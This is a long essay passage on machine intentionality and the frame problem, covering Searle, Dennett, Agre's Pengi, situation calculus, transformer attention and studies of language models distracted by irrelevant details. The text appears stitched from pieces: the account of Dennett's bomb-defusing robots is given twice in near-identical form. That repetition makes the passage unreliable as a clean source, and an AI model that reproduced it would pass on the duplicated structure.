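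The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next remark. It would talk like a person, so the intentional stance would predict it well, yet it would have nothing like thoughts. Such a machine is impossible in practice, because even with only 100 sensible remarks at each of 50 turns, it would have to store $100^{50}=10^{100}$ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good conversation is therefore evidence that a real machine does more than look up answers. But Block's example still counts against Dennett's claim about what having beliefs *is*, because it shows that inner organisation matters as well as behaviour.

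Dennett argued that human intentionality is itself derived, beginning with the example of a vending machine in the United States that accepts quarters. Suppose its owner moves it, unaltered, to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. The same internal state may then come to be about the Panamanian coin, because people now use the machine for a different job.

He then imagined someone who wants to survive for centuries in a frozen state and builds a robot to protect her. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots, and over time it may form plans that she never foresaw. If its states have only derived aboutness because it exists to serve her interests, the same reasoning applies to human beings, because natural selection built us in a similar way, as machines that preserve genes. Dennett concluded that our aboutness is no more "original" than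 the robot's would be.

Searle answered that natural selection has no thoughts from which human intentionality could derive. Nobody meant anything by the human brain in the way that someone means something by a map. Evolution explains how creatures with intrinsic intentionality came to exist, just as it explains how creatures with stomachs did, but he thought it had at most a metaphorical kind of purpose. He also thought that a person's thirst is a desire for water whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

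Searle is right that Dennett has changed the meaning of "derived", but Dennett's comparison still weakens the usual reason for dismissing the robot. If human thoughts can be genuine even though they come from a process that served other ends, then the robot's origin in its owner's plans doesn't by itself rule out genuine thoughts. The comparison doesn't show that the robot has any, and a theory that traces the content of human thoughts to evolution must explain how selection determines what a state is about. Theories that derive content from biological function are attempts to explain this.

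### Whose intentions a machine has

People often say that a machine cannot have intentions of its own because it only carries out its designer's. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument for a similar conclusion. Baker held that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that to intend something is to endorse the thought "I shall do it". This requires a first-person perspective that no description can replace. For example, Oedipus can demand that somebody find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. Baker argued that a machine only transforms information according to rules, and that no amount of information about an individual entails "that's me".

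Berkich thinks that this asks too much even of people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree intentionally, and he would lose time if he first had to think of himself as the one who will climb. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention if a desire and a belief cause the action in the right way. The last condition is needed to exclude cases like that of a man who wants to visit London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts it to England without the man noticing. His desire and belief caused him to board, and he arrives where he wanted to go, but only by luck.

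According to Berkich, Baker also thought of programming too narrowly, treating every machine like a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk. But machines can collect information that no programmer gave them and learn from trial and error. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, and the rovers built maps of the terrain and compared possible routes. Berkich calls this intention of the crudest sort and admits that someone still has to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

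The rovers support his claim about routes but not about destinations, which people still chose. The same is true of a learning machine if its designer decides what counts as success. But children don't choose their first desires either, and their later reasons often depend on those desires. So the source of a goal can't be the whole difference between a person and a machine. It may matter more whether the system can question the goal or give it up, and nothing in the account of the rovers suggests that they could do either.

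Intention may have several parts. According to Bridewell, a person's intention stores the result of a decision, commits them to a later action so that they and others can plan around it, and directs their attention. An intention to pick up a pen also has to lead to the choice of a particular pen and then to a suitable movement. In experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, people were less willing to call an act intentional if the person doing it lacked the skill to do it reliably, so a beginner's first bullseye at darts may count as luck. If Bridewell is right, a machine could have some parts of intention without the others, and the question of whether it has intentions may have no clear answer.

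### Whether a chatbot's words need intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* applies this dispute to chatbots by combining its claim about speakers' intentions with the premise that language models have no intentions of the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would probably say that she was wrong, although the other meaning of "bat" would make her sentence true. Her intention therefore seems to decide what the word means.

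In this example, the speaker's intention determines which of two existing English meanings applies. To support its conclusion, the paper also argues that intentions determine which language a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. These intentions can be simple. A child who talks about bats doesn't need the concept of a linguistic convention. It is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she says the word.

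The case against chatbots therefore depends on whether anything inside them plays the role of Sita's two concepts. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that nothing does, partly because a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers in both senses. This is true only of the numbers that enter the network. Each later layer combines them with information from other words, so the numbers for "bat" after "the zookeeper fed the" differ from those after "the cricketer swung the". In 2019 Emily Reif and her colleagues at Google plotted a language model's internal numbers for the word "die" in many sentences, and found separate clusters for the verb and for the object thrown in games. Such clusters remove one of the main reasons for saying that a model cannot have concepts, though they do not prove that it has them.

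Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a speaker can borrow meaning from a community. In their example, Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. They think a language model can refer to him in the same way, because it learned from text in which people used his name. They say that if this requires an intention, it can only be a slight one, such as an intention to keep using words as the community does, and they see no clear argument that models lack it.

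*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* replies that borrowing a name does require an intention. Saul Kripke observed that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer talking about the emperor. The paper adds that a general intention to speak like others cannot settle who "she" is in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Both points are good, but neither shows that a model lacks the intention. According to the paper, Lucy's intention consists in the fact that a concept she acquired from the website explains how she uses the name. Researchers could look for something similar in a model, for example by testing whether it has a state that distinguishes Sita from Maya when it writes "she", and whether changing that state changes what it writes about the glasses.

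Another reply compares a chatbot with a photocopier, whose copies of a book mean something although the machine intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that models preserve the intelligibility of the text they learned from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that training would have produced the same model even if people had used the same sentences in the same patterns to mean entirely different things. That seems correct, but a similar point applies to people. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that two people in identical internal states could mean different things by "water" if their surroundings contained different liquids. So the objection shows that a model's internal state does not fix the meaning of its words, but those who say that meaning comes from the community already accept this.

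### Sampling and choosing

A language model gives every possible next word or piece of a word a probability, and a separate step then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The guest would like some" the model gives "tea" 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.1. An engineer can make the choice more or less random with a setting called the temperature, $T$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

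$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The engineer can also remove the randomness by having the program always pick the most probable word.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that picking words at random does not make a model responsible for what it writes. An agent is responsible for an action only if it can commit itself to that action, which is why we blame someone for a deliberate lie but not for harm done during an epileptic seizure. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own. The paper claims that models lack both and that random selection doesn't provide them.

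The point about randomness is right, but it does little to support the conclusion. If a model did make choices, it could make them while working out the probabilities, before the random step. Tossing a coin to decide between two cafés doesn't show that a person can't choose. Removing the randomness also wouldn't help answer whether the model makes choices.

The paper's account of training is also incomplete. It says that models learn to predict the next word of existing text, without sampling. This describes the first stage, but developers usually then train chatbots by reinforcement learning. The model samples whole answers, a person or program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's later behaviour therefore depends partly on the results of its earlier behaviour. This doesn't establish that the model commits itself to anything, and the developers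 choose the scoring, but the model has done more than learn which words tend to follow others.

The conclusion of *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* depends mainly on the premise that models lack intrinsic intentionality, which the paper supports with Searle's argument and with the claim that symbols need a connection to the world through the senses. Functionalists reply that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever the system is made of. The paper answers that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful *for it*. This answers a cruder theory than functionalism, because functionalists also care about the roles of states inside the system. The paper also notes that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another. If the model could never notice or resolve the conflict, that would be evidence that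 it has no commitments. People contradict themselves too, so a fair test would show the model both statements and check whether its response affects what it does afterwards.

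## How a system decides what is relevant, 1969 to the present

The frame problem, in the broad sense philosophers now use, is how a mechanism can pick out what is relevant without checking everything it knows. For example, a host who has run out of mint tea knows thousands of things about drinks, but has to use the few that bear on what her guest would like instead. The frame problem began as a much narrower problem in logic, which researchers have mostly solved.

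### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted programs to work out the results of actions by logical proof. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* recounts one of their examples, in which a person looks up a telephone number and dials it. They couldn't prove that this would start a conversation until they added the assumption, which nobody would think to mention, that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

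The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. One formula states that painting an object changes its colour, and another that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, the two formulas imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour. To derive that it is still blue, a programmer has to add a statement that moving an object does not change its colour. Such statements are called frame axioms.

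A programmer who writes frame axioms one at a time may need two for each combination of action and property. One states that the property still holds after the action if it held before, and the other that it still doesn't hold if it didn't. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at about $2 \times F \times A$ axioms for $F$ properties and $A$ actions, or about 10,000 for a robot with 50 actions and 100 properties to track.

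The computer scientist Ray Reiter found a way to avoid most of them in 1991. For each property, the programmer lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and assumes that the lists are complete. If $P$ means that an action makes the property $F$ true and $N$ means that it makes $F$ false, a single "successor-state axiom" covers every action:

$$F \text{ after} \iff P \lor (F \text{ before} \land \lnot N)$$

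Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, work this out for being broken. An object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Suppose the robot makes a phone call. That isn't dropping, exploding or repairing, so a cup is broken afterwards only if it was broken before, and nobody had to write an axiom about cups and phone calls. The robot now needs 100 of these axioms and 50 more that state when each action is possible. (It also needs statements that differently named actions are different actions, 1,225 of them for 50 actions, but a program can generate those.)

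Successor-state axioms reduce what the programmer has to write, but after the phone call the robot may still have to work through its properties one by one to conclude that each is unchanged. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates this inferential problem from the representational one, which the axioms solve.

Other researchers gave programs a default rule that nothing changes without evidence that it has. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this could go wrong with an example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. We expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But the facts also fit a story in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story contains one departure from the default, so a simple version of the rule gives no reason to prefer the first. Later versions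 do, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the narrow problem is more or less solved.

Reiter's method relies on the list of effects being complete. Soutchanski warns that it works only sometimes, partly because the programmer also has to write down indirect effects. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon moves too, and the programmer has to have anticipated that. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' wider problems only superficially related to the original one. They do have little to do with logical notation, but the completeness assumption connects them to the original problem because it leaves a person to decide what an action could affect.

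### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the wide problem with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb too.

Daniel Dennett's "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) describes three imaginary robots, each of which must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first, R1, pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. When the designers shout at it to act,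 it replies, "I'm busily ignoring some thousands of implications I have determined to be irrelevant," and the bomb goes off while it is still sitting outside the room.

R1 uses what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which most symbolic programs rely on in some form. It updates the facts that its action is supposed to change and leaves the others as they were. The two later robots don't miss the bomb this way, but they take too long. More knowledge wouldn't help them. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of every effect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find the one number that matters before the bomb exploded. He concludes that an intelligent system has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it.

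Fodor thought the difficulty was more fundamental than speed. Relevance depends on the task. Suppose the robot takes a cup out of the cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. In 1983 Fodor argued that anything could turn out to bear on a belief. For example, news of a strike at a distant port may be a reason not to use the last of the tea. He contrasted this with perception. Two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal, so the visual system evidently doesn't use everything the person knows. Fodor doubted that any computational theory could explain how people can draw on anything they know when forming beliefs.

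The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that fast search does not explain how a system decides what is relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, without reading everything in its vast store, but somebody has already decided to look for bananas and mandolins.

Steven Pinker gave a better answer in *So How Does the Mind Work*. He objects that Fodor models everyday reasoning on science, which a whole community has worked on for centuries. Common sense achieves much less, so there may be no gap between it and what a computational mind could do. Dietrich and Fields similarly argue that Fodor's theory of the mind is committed to ideal rationality. If they are right, a host who forgets about the strike and uses the last of the tea has not failed at thinking. Fodor showed that anything could turn out to be relevant, but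 it doesn't follow that a mind must be able to find everything that is. Still, people sometimes connect things as remote as a strike and a teapot, and do so quickly, which needs explaining.

### Minsky's frames and the regress of contexts

Marvin Minsky had proposed a mechanism ten years before Dennett's story. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he suggested that a person who enters a new situation selects a "frame" from memory, a structure representing a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. (These frames are unrelated to frame axioms.) A frame contains information about what to expect next and what to do if it doesn't happen. It also has slots with default values, so a system can assume there will be a cake until it learns otherwise.

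One of Minsky's examples was a story in which Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. Readers understand that she can't afford the kite, although the story mentions neither money nor presents. A party frame would supply a program with the information that guests normally bring presents and that presents cost money. The program could then infer that Jane can't afford the kite without searching the thousands of other facts it stored about kites and pigs.

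Dreyfus objected that a program needs some way to tell that it is dealing with a birthday party. He argues in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that recognising the situation would take another frame, and choosing that frame would take yet another. In *Cognition in Context* (2008), Wheeler quotes an earlier version of the argument, about vision. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must distinguish relevant features such as hair from shadows, and these features are relevant only in a wider context, such as a home where faces are likely. It must also recognise the home by its relevant features, which in turn depend on a still wider context.

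The example is weaker than the argument. Cheap cameras have detected faces for years without any information about whose home they are in. A program also doesn't have to recognise dots and faces in a fixed order. It can settle on both readings together, as Waltz's program did with the corners of blocks. But a birthday party, unlike a corner, has no complete list of possible readings. If Jane's piggy bank makes no sound when shaken, that might mean she is poor, she keeps banknotes in it, or her brother stole the money.

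Dennett had a more practical worry about frames. They work when events match the stereotype they encode, but when something unexpected happens, a system that relies on them typically can't recover until a designer adds a patch. People use stereotypes too, but they make their own, and nobody had explained how.

### Whether the relevance claim is circular

The regress is a problem for the relevance claim, which explains intentionality by what matters to a task. If a system must already understand tea-making to tell that the milk matters and the pattern on the jug doesn't, then the explanation relies on the understanding it is supposed to explain.

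A defender can point out that a thing may matter to a task whether or not anyone notices, as the bomb mattered to R1's task from the start. But mattering to a task isn't enough for aboutness, because a robot would then have thoughts about every loose floorboard that could trip it, even those it had never detected. The defender therefore needs a system that responds to what matters without relying on a part that already understands the task.

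### Rules of thumb

Perhaps a simple rule can limit the search. Simon had argued since the 1950s that people stop looking when they find an option that is good enough, rather than searching for the best one, an idea known as bounded rationality. People sometimes overlook things as a result, so a robot that does the same is no worse off than we are.

Wheeler thinks rules of thumb don't solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. If the system has to decide when to use a rule, that decision also depends on context. If it uses the rule regardless of context, there is no reason to expect the information the rule leaves out to be irrelevant.

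A rule that ignores context can still pick out relevant things if the world is regular enough. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler counted words in New York Times headlines and found that the longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. Human memory fades in a similar way. A mind that always retrieved recently used facts first would therefore often have the right ones. It would not need a further rule to tell it when to do this, so the regress of rules for applying rules can stop at a habit that suits the environment.

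Rules that favour recent and frequent facts fail in exactly the cases that concerned Fodor. If a guest mentioned a nut allergy once, three years ago, such a rule will rank the allergy low, even though the host needs to remember it before serving the guest marzipan.

### Competition for a shared workspace

Unlike a brain, R2D1 considers implications one at a time. In 2005 the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars used this difference to answer Fodor. In Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run at the same time and compete to put information into a shared workspace. The winner's information then goes out to all the others. Shanahan and Baars argued that no central process has to search for what is relevant, because each specialised process only has to react to what is in the workspace.

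The marzipan example shows how this could work. When the host sees the box, the workspace broadcasts "marzipan". A process that stores facts about ingredients responds with "almonds", which wins the competition for the next broadcast. That triggers the memory of the guest's allergy, and the host puts the box away. Two broadcasts linked marzipan to the allergy, although the connection was not obvious, and no process had to search everything the host knew about the guest.

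This answers the objection about time well, but it explains relevance less well, because the right processes have to win the competition. At the first broadcast, other processes might have responded with "Christmas", "sugar" or "my grandmother", and if one of those had won, the guest might have eaten the marzipan. The competition needs a measure of strength that increases with relevance. The theory doesn't supply one by itself, and the obvious source is experience.

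### Learned weighting of context

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models now use. It has a mechanism called attention, which learns how much each word in a text should affect the processing of another. For the word it is working on, the network calculates a score $s_j$ for each available word $j$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

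$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

When the network gets to "it" in "The cup was in the sink, so the host washed it", the scores might be 3 for "cup", 1 for "sink" and 0 for "host". If we ignore the other words, the weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so information from "cup" has by far the most effect. A real model does this many times in each layer, with different scores.

Training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores, so no programmer writes a rule for which words matter. The network then applies those numbers to every text. Because it never chooses whether to apply them, it doesn't need a frame for choosing the frame, and Dreyfus's regress isn't a problem for this mechanism. He might have agreed, since his argument was about rules and stored descriptions. A standard transformer also gets around R2D1's difficulty by brute force. It compares every word with every earlier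 one, about 50 million pairs for a text of 10,000 words, which is practical because each comparison takes little computation and many run at once.

But the weights never reach zero, so irrelevant words always have some influence. If one relevant word has a score of 5 and 10,000 irrelevant ones have a score of 0, the relevant word gets only about 1.5 per cent of the total weight. It would need a score of about 12 to get 94 per cent. Picking out the relevant words therefore becomes harder as the number of irrelevant ones grows, unless training widens the gap between their scores.

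Tests suggest that language models often fail to pick out what is relevant in a long input. In 2025 Kelly Hong and her colleagues at the company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input got longer, even on simple tasks. The models answered questions about past conversations better when given only the relevant few hundred words than when given the whole history.

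One irrelevant remark can make a language model get a mathematics problem wrong. Iman Mirzadeh and his colleagues at Apple gave models a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. In a 2025 study, Meghana Rajeev and her colleagues added the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to unrelated mathematics problems. This more than doubled a reasoning model's chance of getting the answer wrong.

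More reasoning doesn't always help a model decide what is relevant. Aryo Pradipta Gema and his colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant details about probabilities. Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned, much like R1D1. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better, but when a much simpler question was worded like a famous puzzle, they tended to start solving the puzzle, which Minsky would call picking the wrong frame.

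People, like language models, sometimes use irrelevant numbers when solving arithmetic problems. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children worked out an answer. Nearly every number in a school exercise is needed, so children learn to use them all, and a language model trained on thousands of exercises may well have learned the same habit. If so, the model's errors reflect a sense of relevance learned from texts in which people have usually left out the irrelevant parts, rather than the lack of any such sense.

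We should expect more trouble where people have not already decided what is relevant. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude sold Coke Zero for three dollars next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. When someone offered 100 dollars for six cans of a soft drink that cost about 15 dollars online, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It had the relevant information both times and could surely have explained why it mattered. The shop did much better later that year, with newer models and better tools. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures that made the model check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, so people were again deciding some of what was relevant.

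These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may handle the same tricks correctly, so the failures are poor evidence of a permanent limit. Taken with the models' many successes, they suggest that most of the frame problem has moved into training. A programmer no longer has to list what matters, but the network has to have learned it from examples, and it is least reliable in cases unlike those examples. People may not solve the problem in the same way. Dennett coined the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that works well but has no counterpart in nature, as wheels have none in large animals. Comparing 10,000 words with one another in a fraction of a second may be one.

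The important result for the relevance claim is that a system can often respond to what matters without a part that already understands the task. A critic may say that the understanding has only moved to the people who wrote the training texts. That fairly describes language models, but not every learning system. AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining without seeing any human games. Its board had fixed rules and people had specified what counted as winning, so its situation was very different from a kitchen. AlphaZero still shows that a system given a task can learn to pick out what is relevant without copying someone who already can.

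## Intentionality as the part a thing plays in a task, 1987–2008

AlphaZero learned which moves matter, but nobody has shown that it has thoughts about any of them. A defender of the relevance claim still has to explain how a thing's mattering to a task could make a state be about that thing. The fullest attempt came from two MIT graduate students, Philip Agre and David Chapman, who in the late 1980s wrote a program that plays a video game. Agre took part of the idea from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927).

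### Heidegger's hammer

Heidegger thought that a carpenter at work encounters her hammer as something for hammering, and hardly notices it as an object. He called this readiness-to-hand. He thought philosophers had misdescribed how people ordinarily encounter things by supposing that the carpenter perceives an object of a certain shape and weight and then recalls that it is useful for driving nails. In a 1925 lecture course, which Dreyfus quotes, he said that in a room we are first given the "for writing", the "for going in and out" and the "for illuminating", rather than the desk, the door and the lamp.

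A hammer is for hammering only because there are also nails, boards and people who build things. Wheeler illustrates these kinds of connections with his own work. He is using a computer in his office to write a paper analysing the frame problem, and he does this for the sake of being an academic. The computer is also connected with his son's games, and so with how long a good parent would let him play them. If Heidegger is right, a programmer can't capture what a hammer is by adding the label "for hammering" to a description of some wood and steel.

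The hammer becomes noticeable when something goes wrong, for example when it is too heavy or missing. In Wheeler's example, a driver with a puncture sees a damaged tyre that is holding her up, not a lump of rubber with a measurable mass. She would have to step back from the journey altogether, as a scientist might, to see the tyre as an object whose properties have nothing to do with her plans. Heidegger called this detached way of encountering things presence-at-hand.

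These are descriptions of experience, so Papert's remark about the blue sky applies to them. Heidegger observed that we hear a motorcycle and not a pure noise, but the ear must still start from changes in air pressure. His account does not show that a mechanism must begin with meaningful things, but it does suggest that a mechanism's states might be about the parts things play in what the agent is doing.

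### A program that fights bees

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) argued that people continually decide what to do now, even when they have made a plan. Their program, also called Pengi, controls a cartoon penguin in a maze of ice cubes. Bees can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, but the penguin can kill bees only by kicking ice cubes at them.

A conventional program would give each bee a name such as BEE-34, record where each one was, and work out its moves from that record. Pengi instead has states for things like the-bee-I-am-attacking, which refers to whichever bee the penguin is attacking. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, called this deictic representation. Words like "this" and "here" are deictic because what they refer to depends on who uses them and where. A deictic representation picks out whatever currently fills a role in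 the agent's activity, not a particular object. If the penguin gives up on one bee and chases another, the same circuits handle the new bee, and the program doesn't need to record that the bees are different.

Pengi's visual system can put markers on things on the screen and keep them there as the things move. Suppose a bee is in line with an ice cube, and the penguin is slightly below and to the left of the cube.

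1. One marker stays on the penguin throughout the game and another stays on the bee that Pengi is currently dealing with. A third moves among the other moving things nearby. If it finds a bee that is closer to the penguin, Pengi switches its attention to that bee.
2. Pengi checks the nearby ice cubes one after another for something to kick. A cube is suitable if there is free space between it and the bee, if it is not already moving, and if the bee is not both closer to it than the penguin is and heading towards it. In that last case the bee might get there first and kick the cube at the penguin.
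3. The penguin is not level with the cube, so Pengi moves it up until it is.
4. The penguin is now level with the cube but not next to it, so Pengi moves it to the right.
5. The penguin is next to the cube and kicks it at the bee.

Pengi repeatedly checks all the conditions and chooses each move to suit the present situation, without storing these steps as a plan. If the bee flies out of line after the third step, the penguin no longer has a reason to go to the cube, so it stops. In its best trick, Pengi kicks one cube so that it stops against another, in line with a bee, and then kicks the first cube again at the bee. It has no record of the first kick when it makes the second. Agre compared this with the General Problem Solver, except that Pengi reduces differences from its goal by acting rather than by trying out steps on descriptions.

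The part of Pengi that makes decisions consists of several hundred simple logic gates and has no memory apart from the markers. Pengi played slightly better than Agre, who was a beginner.

Pengi does better than GPS when someone renames its parts. Agre said that a phrase like "the-bee-I-am-attacking" is a convenience for the theorist and not a symbol in the machine. An engineer could call the wire W17, and it would still respond to the bee that the penguin is chasing, because the markers connect it to that bee. But Agre and Chapman had only simulated the visual system. It found the bees by looking them up in the game's data, where a programmer had already labelled them as bees. Agre denied that Pengi, or any other computer, understood what it was doing.

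Some critics doubted that the method would work outside such a game. In 1989 the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg argued that a system that reacts to each situation without planning would have to store far too many responses. Even 30 yes-or-no features give over a billion combinations. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman replied with a program that used Pengi's methods to solve Ginsberg's puzzle of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The program looked only at the blocks that had a role in the next move, so it didn't need a response for every arrangement.

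Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, disputed the claim that such programs use no symbols. Simon thought a state that stands for the bee under attack is a symbol in the ordinary sense. He may well be right, but this would not undermine the relevance claim, which is about what makes a state stand for something, not what to call it.

People seem to use deictic representations too. *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition* (Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. They usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, apparently once to see which colour to pick up and again to see where to put it. They could have memorised several blocks at a time, but "the block I am looking at" was enough for the next step.

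### When two situations count as the same

Agre gave no formal definition of a role, but research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, supplies something close to one. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe state abstraction as treating groups of situations as indistinguishable by ignoring irrelevant information. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of a task that lists the possible situations, the actions, their likely results and the rewards.)

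Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared several criteria for deciding which information is irrelevant. One of them uses the best attainable value of an action. This is written $Q^*(s,a)$, and it means the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible. The agent may treat situations $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the same if

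$$Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Suppose a robot is in the middle of three squares in a row. The exit is on the right, behind a locked door, and a key is on the left, which the robot picks up if it goes there. The robot gets 10 points for leaving and loses 1 point for each move, including an attempt to go through the door without the key.

| Situation in the middle square | Best value after going right | Best value after going left |
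|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked, robot has no key | 9 | 7 |
| Door unlocked, robot has the key | 9 | 7 |
| Door locked, robot has the key | 9 | 7 |
| Door locked, robot has no key | 6 | 7 |

If the door is unlocked, going right takes the robot out in one move, for 9 points. Going left first means that it needs three moves, for 7 points. Having the key changes neither number, so the robot can ignore it. If the door is locked and the robot has no key, going right wastes a move. The robot then has to go left for the key and come back, which takes four moves in all and leaves 6 points. The key now makes a difference of 3 points to going right. (Researchers have since put a language model in a similar grid with keys and doors.)

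If the door is unlocked and bringing the key out is worth another 5 points, going right is worth 14 points to a robot that has the key and 9 to one that doesn't. The key matters even though there is nothing to unlock, so a robot without the key should fetch it.

In the original task, three of the four situations have the same values. A robot that used this criterion could therefore have a single state for all three, which we might call the-way-out-is-open-to-me. This state is very much like one of Pengi's. It is about what the key and the lock together allow the robot to do, rather than about either object.

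A coarser criterion in the same family requires only that the same action be best in both situations. By that standard, a robot with the key can treat the left and middle squares alike, since it should go right from either. It would make every move correctly without a state about its location. A task can therefore require very little aboutness, and a defender of the relevance claim has to say which criterion fixes what a state is about. Best values are a more natural choice than best actions because a robot that compares options needs a value for each, but this is an engineering reason rather than one based on the nature of thought.

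None of these criteria gives a robot a way to discover what is irrelevant, and calculating the best values requires solving the task first. Jong and Stone note that an earlier criterion requires a true model of the environment, and that discovering such structure is harder than learning how to act. Their solution was to have a system learn which features it could ignore in easy tasks and apply the result to hard ones. But Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that abstraction always discards information and may leave an agent unable to represent a good way of acting. If the robot learns to ignore keys in a building without locks, it will get stuck in the first building that has a lock.

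### Four hard cases

The relevance claim works best for cases where one object falls under two descriptions. Agre was reading a newspaper outside a café when the wind began to lift it, so he put his coffee mug on top. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the newspaper started to blow away. The mug was both the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the-paperweight-holding-down-my-papers, and what he knew about it in one role did not affect what he did with it in the other. A friend of his used the office water cooler both to drink and to wet the inside of his dry nose. After someone moved the cooler, the friend always went to the right place when he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old place when his nose was dry. Similarly, the host can want to please the-friend-my-sister-brought and not the-inspector-who-closed-my-café, because nothing has yet connected the two roles.

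It is harder to explain how a person distinguishes two descriptions that play the same role. The grid robot has a single state for both an unlocked door and a locked door with the key in hand, but anyone can tell these thoughts apart. A defender can answer that people have many tasks and the two situations will differ for at least one of them, such as returning the key to its owner. This is plausible, but it means that what a thought is about depends on tasks the thinker is not doing at the time, so the claim has to cover an agent's whole range of tasks.

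The opposite problem concerns particular people and things. Pengi treats all bees alike, but the host is pleased to see her sister's friend, and would not be thinking of the friend if a perfect double had come instead. Agre replied that we learn a person's name only when that person acquires a distinctive significance for us, and that names belong to language, which Pengi didn't have. His reply explains when we keep track of individuals, but a machine would need something besides deictic representation to keep track of them.

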